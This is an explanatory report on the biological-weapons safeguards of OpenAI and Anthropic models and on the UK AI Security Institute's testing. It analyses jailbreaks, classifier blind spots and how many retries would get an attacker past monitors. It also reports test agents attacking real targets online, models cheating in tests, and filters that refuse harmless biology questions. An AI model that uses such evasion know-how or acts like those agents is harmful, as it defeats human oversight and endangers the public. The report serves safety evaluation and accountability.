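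The institute's list of red-team posts up to 23 November contains no safeguard report on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from the two companies. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also had no card for GPT-6.2 Astra among its recent updates on 24 November. The institute may still have tested both models, because its results often appear in a company's documents or not at all.

### What the institute publishes, and what it keeps back

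The institute's posts in 2026 named models when describing their hacking abilities, their tendency to cheat in tests and, in Astra's case, a willingness to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also publishes research on attack methods, including February's automated attack on the best-defended systems. But it has published little about how well each model's safeguards held or whether the company repaired them. It says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but readers can't learn from that which chatbot improved.

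This is an old complaint. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written when the institute's main reports covered o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noted that it had published only two detailed evaluations. The institute also had results for 22 anonymous models, which testers had attacked 1.8 million times, and all 22 proved vulnerable. Because the models weren't named, a hospital or bank choosing a chatbot couldn't tell from these results which was the least vulnerable.

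There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes it, and OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report private partly because the details could help attackers. Naming the weakest chatbot would tell malicious users where to start. Companies would also be less willing to share prototypes and their monitors' reasoning if they expected the details to be made public. Since the institute can't compel companies to cooperate, a strict publication rule might leave it with much less to report, even though it would be freer to publish.

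The counterargument is that companies feel less pressure to fix flaws the public can't see. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often address this by telling the manufacturer privately and setting a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which they publish. In September 2025 the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far such methods could work for AI safeguards.

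A disclosure deadline works best when the manufacturer can remove the flaw completely. If OpenAI blocks one jailbreak but several similar ones still work, publishing the original after 90 days could help attackers find the others. The harm from biological weapons could be severe enough that the institute should probably never publish the jailbreak itself. That is a reason to withhold prompts and recipes, but not to keep the public from knowing that a named company received a serious report and whether it had fixed the flaw some months later.

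Companies and governments also lack a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks they unlock, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others can obtain them. The institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak would presumably score high on the number of tasks, but it might score low on how easily others can obtain it, because experts developed it and the institute didn't publish it. Publishing such a score could inform readers better than the "six hours" figure does while revealing very little to attackers.

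The voluntary arrangement has continued despite strain. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, the Cabinet Office said the two were still working closely together, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Neither side said then whether the UK would get the model later. The institute has also expanded its work with other companies. It extended the scope of its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

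Testers need models without safeguards to do their work properly, but each copy adds risk, so companies have a reasonable concern about sharing them. During a hacking test in 2026, AI agents run by the AI Security Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse classifiers for hacking switched off, took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later tightened its security.

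When reporting its own failure, the institute published the number of runs, the number of harmful actions and the names of the models involved. It could do something similar for safeguard tests without revealing any attack, by publishing the model and version, the general subject, whether testers found a universal jailbreak, and whether they had tested the final repair. It nearly did this for GPT-5.5. Hashim could criticise the unverified fix only because the institute had disclosed that it couldn't verify it.

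## How ChatGPT's biological safeguards work and what OpenAI's tests show

Because the institute publishes little about named chatbots, most public numbers on ChatGPT's biological safeguards come from OpenAI. Many are in the GPT-5.6 system card, which covers three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

### The attacker OpenAI plans for

Under its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology if it could help a novice make and use a known biological threat. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a human. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

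The evidence for that rating is mixed. Sol scored 55.5% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while 36 virologists had averaged 22.1%. But it scored only 43.5% on fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, below OpenAI's 54% threshold for a strong expert.

ChatGPT's Instant models, which do little reasoning before they answer, reached this level later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes the first Instant model that the company treated as High and gave the matching biological safeguards. Before then, a user's chances of getting a dangerous answer from ChatGPT may have depended on which model replied.

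OpenAI expects an attacker to probe persistently for biological information that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It hypothesizes that such a person would need repeated help, tailored to their situation, over many steps. Each question gives ChatGPT another chance to refuse and OpenAI another reason to examine the account. OpenAI is therefore less concerned about a single answer getting past one safeguard, and relies on frequent refusals and bans to frustrate the attacker.

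This is plausible for beginners but less so for trained people. OpenAI's listed concerns also include helping experts create or modify known threats, and an expert might need only one answer. The friction also doesn't carry over between companies. Someone ChatGPT has refused ten times can ask another chatbot, where their account has a clean record.

To decide what the safeguards should block, OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. The company considered lone individuals, groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents. It keeps the scenarios private but has shown them to some trusted outsiders.

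OpenAI is also preparing for models that reach the Critical level. It drew up four scenarios involving new threats and used this work to develop six test tasks. When red-teamers attempted those tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of what OpenAI calls their "key prompts". The company calls this an early result and is still adding scenarios and prompts.

### From the prompt to the ban

OpenAI uses real, synthetic and partly synthetic conversations about dangerous organisms and high-risk laboratory work to train ChatGPT's refusals. It trains its classifiers separately so that they are less likely to share the model's weaknesses.

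With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a safeguard that works while the model is writing. On Sol and Terra, an activation classifier checks the model's activations, the numbers its network computes to produce each word, for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When it detects one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content and either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

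A coded or euphemistic request might get past a filter that checks only its wording. But the model still has to work out what the request is about to answer it, and that may show in its activations. OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model because the activation patterns differ between models. Luna doesn't have these classifiers, and OpenAI reserves the pausing system for higher-risk uses.

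OpenAI also scans conversations on all three models in two stages. A fast topic classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything high-risk. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so running the slower model only on these topics presumably saves a great deal of computing.

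The weakness of the arrangement is that the safety reasoner checks only the messages that the topic classifier sends it. If the classifier doesn't recognize a request as biological, the more accurate safety reasoner never checks it. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier and escalates a message if any of them flags it.

The scan is also stricter than the model's own refusals. It restricts some help that has legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process. The system can therefore cut off the model partway through answering a virologist's reasonable question.

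An account that triggers enough warnings gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology, or ban it. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool" because legitimate work can trigger the same warnings.

Enforcement is harder when people reach the model through another company's product. That company can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without punishing everyone else. But the identifier is optional, and without it one person's suspicious questions are mixed in with other users' questions, so the pattern that account review looks for may be hard to see.

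OpenAI offers Trusted Access for Biology Research, formerly the Life Science Special Access programme, for scientists whose work is affected by these blocks. It is open to organisations, while the equivalent programme for hacking also accepts individuals. OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use, then allows some of the riskier answers it blocks for the public. It keeps monitoring these users and still blocks the most dangerous categories of help.

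An independent researcher or a student at a small college may therefore be unable to get access. The programme also gives attackers a new target, since a stolen account at an approved laboratory would be more valuable to them than an ordinary one.

### Refusal scores

OpenAI tests the model's refusals with the other safeguards switched off. Its biology test has three groups of prompts: severe ones, dual-use ones, and harmless ones about advanced biology. The table combines figures OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and with GPT-6 Astra.

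| Model | Severe prompts handled safely | Dual-use prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

GPT-5.4 was fairly safe, but it refused about three in ten harmless prompts, which must have frustrated biologists. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in 90. However, it gave unsafe responses to 5.7% of severe prompts, compared with 4.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called this a "slight safety regression", which is fair in absolute terms, but the rate rose by about a third. The company didn't publish the number of prompts or the margin of error for this test, so some of the difference could be noise.

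GPT-6 Astra gave about two unsafe responses per thousand severe prompts, compared with 57 for Sol. Refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting that refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this setting is for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Astra scored 97.7% for safety at the stricter setting. The setting lets OpenAI restrict a suspicious account without banning it, which is useful when the suspicion may be wrong.

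None of these scores measures how often ChatGPT as a whole blocks harmless questions, because the table doesn't count cases where the scan blocks a prompt that the model is willing to answer.

### How much the layers add

OpenAI tests its monitoring system separately and measures recall, the share of prohibited cases that a monitor catches. For biology, it reported recall of 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. The test cases included borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, cases from the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hadn't seen in practice. Subject experts checked them.

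The company describes these as end-to-end results but doesn't explain how the overall figure combines the other two. The overall figure is higher than both, so a case probably counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer.

On that reading, we can estimate how much the second chance helps. The prompt check misses 12.3% of cases and the answer check misses 10.3%. If they made mistakes independently on the same cases, both would miss about 1.3% (12.3% of 10.3%). The reported overall miss rate is 5.2%, four times as high.

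The two checks seem to share blind spots. When the answer check misses a case, the prompt check also misses it about half the time. If their misses were independent, this would happen about one time in eight. The overlap isn't surprising, since both checks rely on the same kind of topic classifier and safety reasoner. Some of the shared misses may also be borderline cases on which experts would disagree. The prompt check still helps, because the answer check alone would have missed 10.3% of cases.

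At a miss rate of 5.2%, someone who asks three prohibited questions has about a one in 7,100 chance of getting all three answers on the first try, if each result is independent. But a real attacker could try again after each block. On average, it would take about 19 attempts to get one answer and about 58 to get three, including 55 failed attempts.

This person could make 58 attempts in an afternoon. But 55 blocked requests about biological weapons should attract attention long before the third answer arrives, and that might stop them. The monitor's recall therefore matters partly because the requests it catches give account reviewers evidence. OpenAI doesn't publish how many blocks lead to a ban or how quickly bans happen.

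A universal jailbreak would undermine even the reassuring figure. If an attacker's phrasing has the same 5.2% chance of getting the first answer through, but after that works nine times in ten on later questions, the chance of getting all three answers at the first try is about one in 24.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor could reach 100% by blocking everything. Judging the 94.8% figure properly requires the same system's false alarm rate, which OpenAI didn't give alongside it.

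The score also depends heavily on who decides which requests should be refused. When SecureBio ran its BioTIER test on GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards active, the system refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, counting answers without real substance as refusals. It allowed 99% of the harmless ones. The 66.2% result doesn't refute the 94.8% figure, because the gap most likely arises from SecureBio wanting chatbots to refuse requests that OpenAI permits. SecureBio also noted that the answers Sol did give varied considerably in risk. OpenAI reports that the refusal figure rose to 82.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell to 95.3%.

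### Fixed tests and adapting attackers

A monitor with a 5.2% miss rate might miss cases more or less at random, so an attacker would have to rely on luck every time. But it could have the same miss rate if it caught nearly everything except requests written in one unusual style, which happened to make up about 5% of the test. An attacker who discovered that style could then get past the monitor almost every time.

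OpenAI can't tell these apart from the average alone. Attackers try different approaches, notice what gets through, and do more of it, rather than drawing questions at random from OpenAI's test set. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Recall on a fixed set of cases doesn't measure that effort.

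OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of hostile prompts, written by AI models it had instructed to jailbreak earlier versions of GPT. It ran the tests without the production classifiers. Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biological prompts, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra favours Astra. OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat older models, so Sol's poor result of 10.3% is unsurprising, and Astra hadn't yet faced an equally large set of prompts chosen because they defeated Astra. OpenAI acknowledges the first problem. To avoid overstating Astra's improvement, it sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used in Astra's training. Astra therefore learned more than how to recognise a particular set of attacks, but it is harder to say whether it learned enough to resist a new kind of attacker.

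The result also shows why ordinary refusal scores are a poor guide to protection under attack. Sol handled 94.3% of severe prompts safely in the ordinary test. If its refusals and the monitor failed independently, and if scores from different tests could be combined, about 0.3% of severe requests would get past both. If jailbreaks defeated nine in ten refusals, the figure would be 4.7%, almost the same as with no refusals at all. It would be higher still if the jailbreaks also weakened the monitor.

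The cheaper models in the GPT-6 family were less resistant to jailbreaks than Astra. GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biological jailbreaks and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.0%. Sol had matched Astra's 99.8% in the ordinary test, so the difference between them appeared only under attack. An attacker can choose which model to target, and Sol may be capable enough to be worth attacking, since it scored 50.6% on the virology troubleshooting questions, well above OpenAI's 31% threshold.

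In another test, automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and change tactics based on its replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding, because a model that withstood each attempt 98% of the time would have only about a 36% chance of withstanding 50 independent attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. But the attackers used strategies from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and this test also leaves out the classifiers and bans. The UK institute's testers fill some of these gaps, although their published results on GPT-5.6 concerned hacking.

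OpenAI has also paid outsiders to look for biological jailbreaks. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical challenge. It made a similar offer for GPT-5. Participants needed OpenAI's approval and had to keep their findings confidential.

A bounty has the advantage that contestants can adapt, and a successful entry proves that a universal jailbreak exists. An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence that no such jailbreak exists, unless OpenAI also disclosed how many skilled people had tried and for how long. The safeguards chapters of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards contain no bounty results to compare with the recall figures.

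### GPT-6.2 Astra

Astra's improvement didn't fully carry over to its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the same date as its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI observed that jailbreak resistance had got worse and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thought the adjustment only partly made up for the lost resistance. A stricter boundary can make a model decline more kinds of request without making it better at recognising a disguised one.

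Outside testers found a more specific fault before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models refuse to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2.1% of the requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

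In some cases the model replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. That was safer than using the original, but SecureBio pointed out that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported the problem four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test with the classifiers still off. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked every request from the start, so ordinary customers would not have noticed the problem, and a test of only those versions would have missed it.

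The fault still mattered because a jailbreak could defeat the classifiers, and OpenAI might disable them for a trusted user. The model's own refusals would then have been the main remaining obstacle, and it had almost stopped refusing requests on this subject. OpenAI had an independent check of the repair before release, which it had lacked for the final hacking safeguards on GPT-5.5. But SecureBio's 100% result came from the same test that had exposed the fault, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had restored the model's caution more widely or had only fixed its response to this one kind of request.

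## How Claude's biological safeguards work and what Anthropic's tests show

Anthropic's most detailed public evidence about Claude's safeguards is about its classifiers, especially how often paid attackers get past them and how long that takes. OpenAI's main biology figures come from fixed sets of test cases, so the two companies have mostly measured different things. They also handle blocked questions differently. When a biology question triggers the newest filters on Claude's strongest public model, Anthropic often passes the question to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing to answer.

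### From ASL-3 to CB-1

Until May 2025, Anthropic released every Claude model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). At that level, it trained the models to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protected their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from opportunistic theft. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3, which Anthropic intended to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states.

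The main addition was a set of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time. Under the safeguards plan Anthropic published with the model, more powerful classifiers also search for jailbreaks offline, and some users are exempt from the blocking. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing these safeguards when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require ASL-3.

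Under the current policy, these safeguards apply to models that reach an ability level called CB-1 (CB stands for chemical and biological). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The CB-2 level concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic still calls the CB-1 safeguards "ASL-3 protections", so both names appear in its 2026 documents.

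The policy has also changed. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an Anthropic system card, describes a February 2026 version that puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further change to the threshold for new weapons. So verdicts from different months may be based on slightly different standards.

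In September 2025 only the Opus 4 family had the blocking classifiers. By June 2026 Anthropic had put them on all its recent frontier models. It treated Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1, and did the same with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. It judged that the cheaper Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't already develop such weapons, but was less sure how much it might speed up those who could.

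Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an 11-month gap in classifier coverage. The company also downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The gap doesn't mean that any contractor asked for something dangerous, and contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers. But no test of the classifiers' accuracy would have revealed the gap, because such tests don't check whether the classifiers are switched on.

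### How Anthropic trains the filters

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules it uses to train them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Anthropic staff first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and block. The published chemistry example allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted ones. A model without refusal training then writes questions covering the whole list, with both harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. It also adds a large pool of harmless material to teach the classifier what not to block.

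Staff can therefore respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for enough real people to ask for help with a weapon. But a mistake in the rules carries over into the training data, and a danger that nobody thought to write down may be missing from both.

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude wrote, the answer classifier estimated how likely it was that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate went above a set limit, the system cut the answer off.

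Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten prohibited questions. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success was due to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

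The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without classifiers. The new version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

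These figures are out of date, and they were easy to misread even in 2025 because they describe two different versions of the system. Bounty participants attacked the strict prototype, while the version with the acceptable refusal rate was evaluated with automated tests about chemistry. Neither result shows that a practical system could have withstood 3,000 hours of people trying to get past its biology safeguards.

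### The 2026 redesign

In further testing, Anthropic found attacks that got past the 2025 design, which checked a prompt and its answer separately. Those checks could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together, as the company had also learned from government testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the question. The new classifier let fewer serious jailbreaks through but cost 50% more to run.

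They then cut the cost in two steps. First they added a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can make that stage very sensitive without annoying users.

The second step was to screen with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a harm score. Claude already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged as harmful.

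In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system blends the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The blend works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. This is an advantage over OpenAI's two checks, which seem to miss the same things.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it gets at least six of eight prohibited questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

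| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The large saving in cost is hard to dispute, but the evidence for greater strength is thinner because it rests on a single jailbreak in the final round. If the final version had been no stronger than the original design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been exactly as strong as the two-stage version, that chance would have been about 48%. These estimates assume that the attempts were independent and the testers equally good, which probably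 wasn't the case. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty between rounds.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues reported no universal jailbreak, since nobody got all eight questions answered in the required detail. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a subject, so the high-risk jailbreak, which worked on six of the eight, may well count.

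Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. This fits what the government testers reported in 2025 and suggests that a bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that a determined team of specialists would find.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first looks. Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its later implementation of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. Both intermediate versions refused a smaller share than the final one.

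Attacks that get past the filters may also make the model's answers less accurate. Anthropic tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while giving it difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A beginner who couldn't spot the errors would be badly served by those answers. But one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, which suggests that someone could find a third that reduces it even less.

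### Ability in the newest models

The biology results in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mostly measure what the underlying model can do without its safeguards. The model scored 56% on the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI also uses, far above the experts' average. It scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It was less reliable at designing DNA that would get past suppliers' safety checks, producing workable designs for only 2 of 10 pathogens.

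A harmless exercise produced the result that worried Anthropic most. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an AI specialist and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

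There were only six teams, so luck could have produced the same ranking even if the specialists still had some advantage. All six teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate.

Other tests showed weaknesses in the model. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Expert reviewers said the model tended to propose complicated designs instead of simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it sometimes invented data or continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic couldn't test the designs in a laboratory.

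The company concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new weapon and materially improve the team's chances. It rated the risk of catastrophe from such weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

Outside organisations contributed to the assessment. Biodefence specialists at the consultancy Deloitte rated the model above its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, compared the new model with 57 people from the American job market at predicting how RNA sequences would perform. The model scored above the group's 90th percentile.

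The September card for Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in biology, and several of the old weaknesses remained. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic also found that the model behaved better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse when the misuse involved surveillance or influence operations.

For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with different tasks. One concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of its 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging whether an idea was new.

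Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what score would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair because Anthropic weighs many results together, which is sensible when each is weak but makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the equivalent decision for Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

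A more basic gap in the published evidence is that it shows much less about how well Fable 5's biological safeguards work than about why the model needs strong ones. The Fable 5 card has a chapter on how the institute, bounty hunters and others attacked the model's hacking safeguards, but no equivalent for biology. The fullest public test of the classifiers under attack is probably still the January paper, which covers Sonnet 4.5.

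### Blocking almost all biology

Fable 5 has a second, much broader set of biology classifiers on top of the ASL-3 ones. Anthropic added them because it thought the model was close to CB-2, and at first they blocked almost every biology question. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but preferred it to delaying the whole model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

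The Claude apps automatically send a blocked question to the latest Opus model and notify the user of the change. Businesses that build on Claude get an error by default but can turn on the same fallback. Opus 4.8 was the substitute at launch, and Opus 5 had replaced it by August. Opus 5.5 would make a poor substitute because Anthropic considered it capable enough to need the same filters.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that an update had cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable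 5 for their work.

Anthropic gave no matching figure for dangerous questions, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without detection rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether part of the 85% fall in false alarms came from letting more dangerous requests through.

In the autumn, one Anthropic model was still leaving many harmless prompts unanswered. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) showed that the share it answered rose from about 37% to 57% over a few days in early November, which left more than four in ten unanswered.

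Anthropic offers researchers a form of trusted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The vetting has to consider more than qualifications. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

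Classifiers don't help if someone steals the model itself. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such states were currently making this a priority.

### The crop pathogen and the older model

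Anthropic was already offering older models as substitutes before Fable 5. When New York Times reporters asked Claude about a crop disease, it refused to answer. Kevin Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to block this particular threat. But the older model Claude suggested instead described in detail the "optimal conditions" for the microbe to destroy thousands of acres of an important crop.

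Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said the company had intended this, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The newspaper didn't name either version or publish the answer.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for some dangers, such as a new model's ability to find a flaw in an experiment or combine results from several fields. An older model that can't do this well is safer even if it answers every question. The fallback also spares a farmer or a student from a flat refusal when they ask about something like the weather in which a crop disease spreads, which could well be ordinary agricultural advice. This may let Anthropic set its filters more strictly than users would otherwise tolerate.

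But the fallback achieves little if the danger lies in a fact, because an older model may know the fact just as well. Anthropic had apparently decided that this microbe deserved a special block, so it is hard to see why the conversation should continue on an older model without that block. Perhaps the company blocked only the newer model's deeper analysis and was content for users to get basic information elsewhere, but Sanderford's reported answer doesn't establish that.

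"Less likely" is also a claim about averages, while the reporters had an actual answer. Anthropic could have defended that answer by showing that it was harmless or that the newer model would have given a more dangerous one, but it published neither comparison.

Anthropic's later test results give the argument mixed support. On the virology troubleshooting test, Mythos 5 scored 56%, Opus 4.7 scored 50% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%, all more than twice the experts' score. On one of the long pathogen tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77, a difference Anthropic attributed to Mythos 5's shorter answers. The results show that moving down a version doesn't remove much knowledge of known pathogens, though these weren't necessarily the models the reporters used.

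The fallback is therefore easier to justify for Fable 5's broader filters, which Anthropic designed to restrict frontier research. The difference between the models matters more for that research, and Opus 4.8 had the ASL-3 classifiers to catch requests about known weapons. The protection is less certain for crop diseases, since those classifiers target a narrow range of catastrophic weapons and may not cover every agricultural threat. Anthropic could test the fallback by sending a sample of blocked questions to both models and having biologists grade each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

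### Comparing Anthropic's evidence with OpenAI's

The virology troubleshooting test is the closest comparison of the two models' abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, but each company ran the test itself, so the half-point difference isn't meaningful. The two models, released within weeks of each other, seem to have been about equally good at this kind of question.

The companies' lower thresholds also roughly match. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern helping people with little expertise make a known weapon. The upper thresholds differ more, because OpenAI's Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 requires the model to replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams develop new weapons, which sounds closer to Critical than to CB-2. OpenAI might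 well apply Critical more strictly than its wording suggests, but being below the upper threshold still means something different at each company.

The detection figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's monitor flagged 94.8% of prohibited cases. In Anthropic's nearest equivalent, a test on about 7,000 exchanges produced by human attackers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. An attack that got past the probe but produced a vague answer would count as a failed attack in that test, so the 1.4% isn't equivalent to the 5.2% of cases that OpenAI's monitor missed. Anthropic did set its probe to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, which makes its result easier to interpret than a detection rate reported without a false alarm rate.

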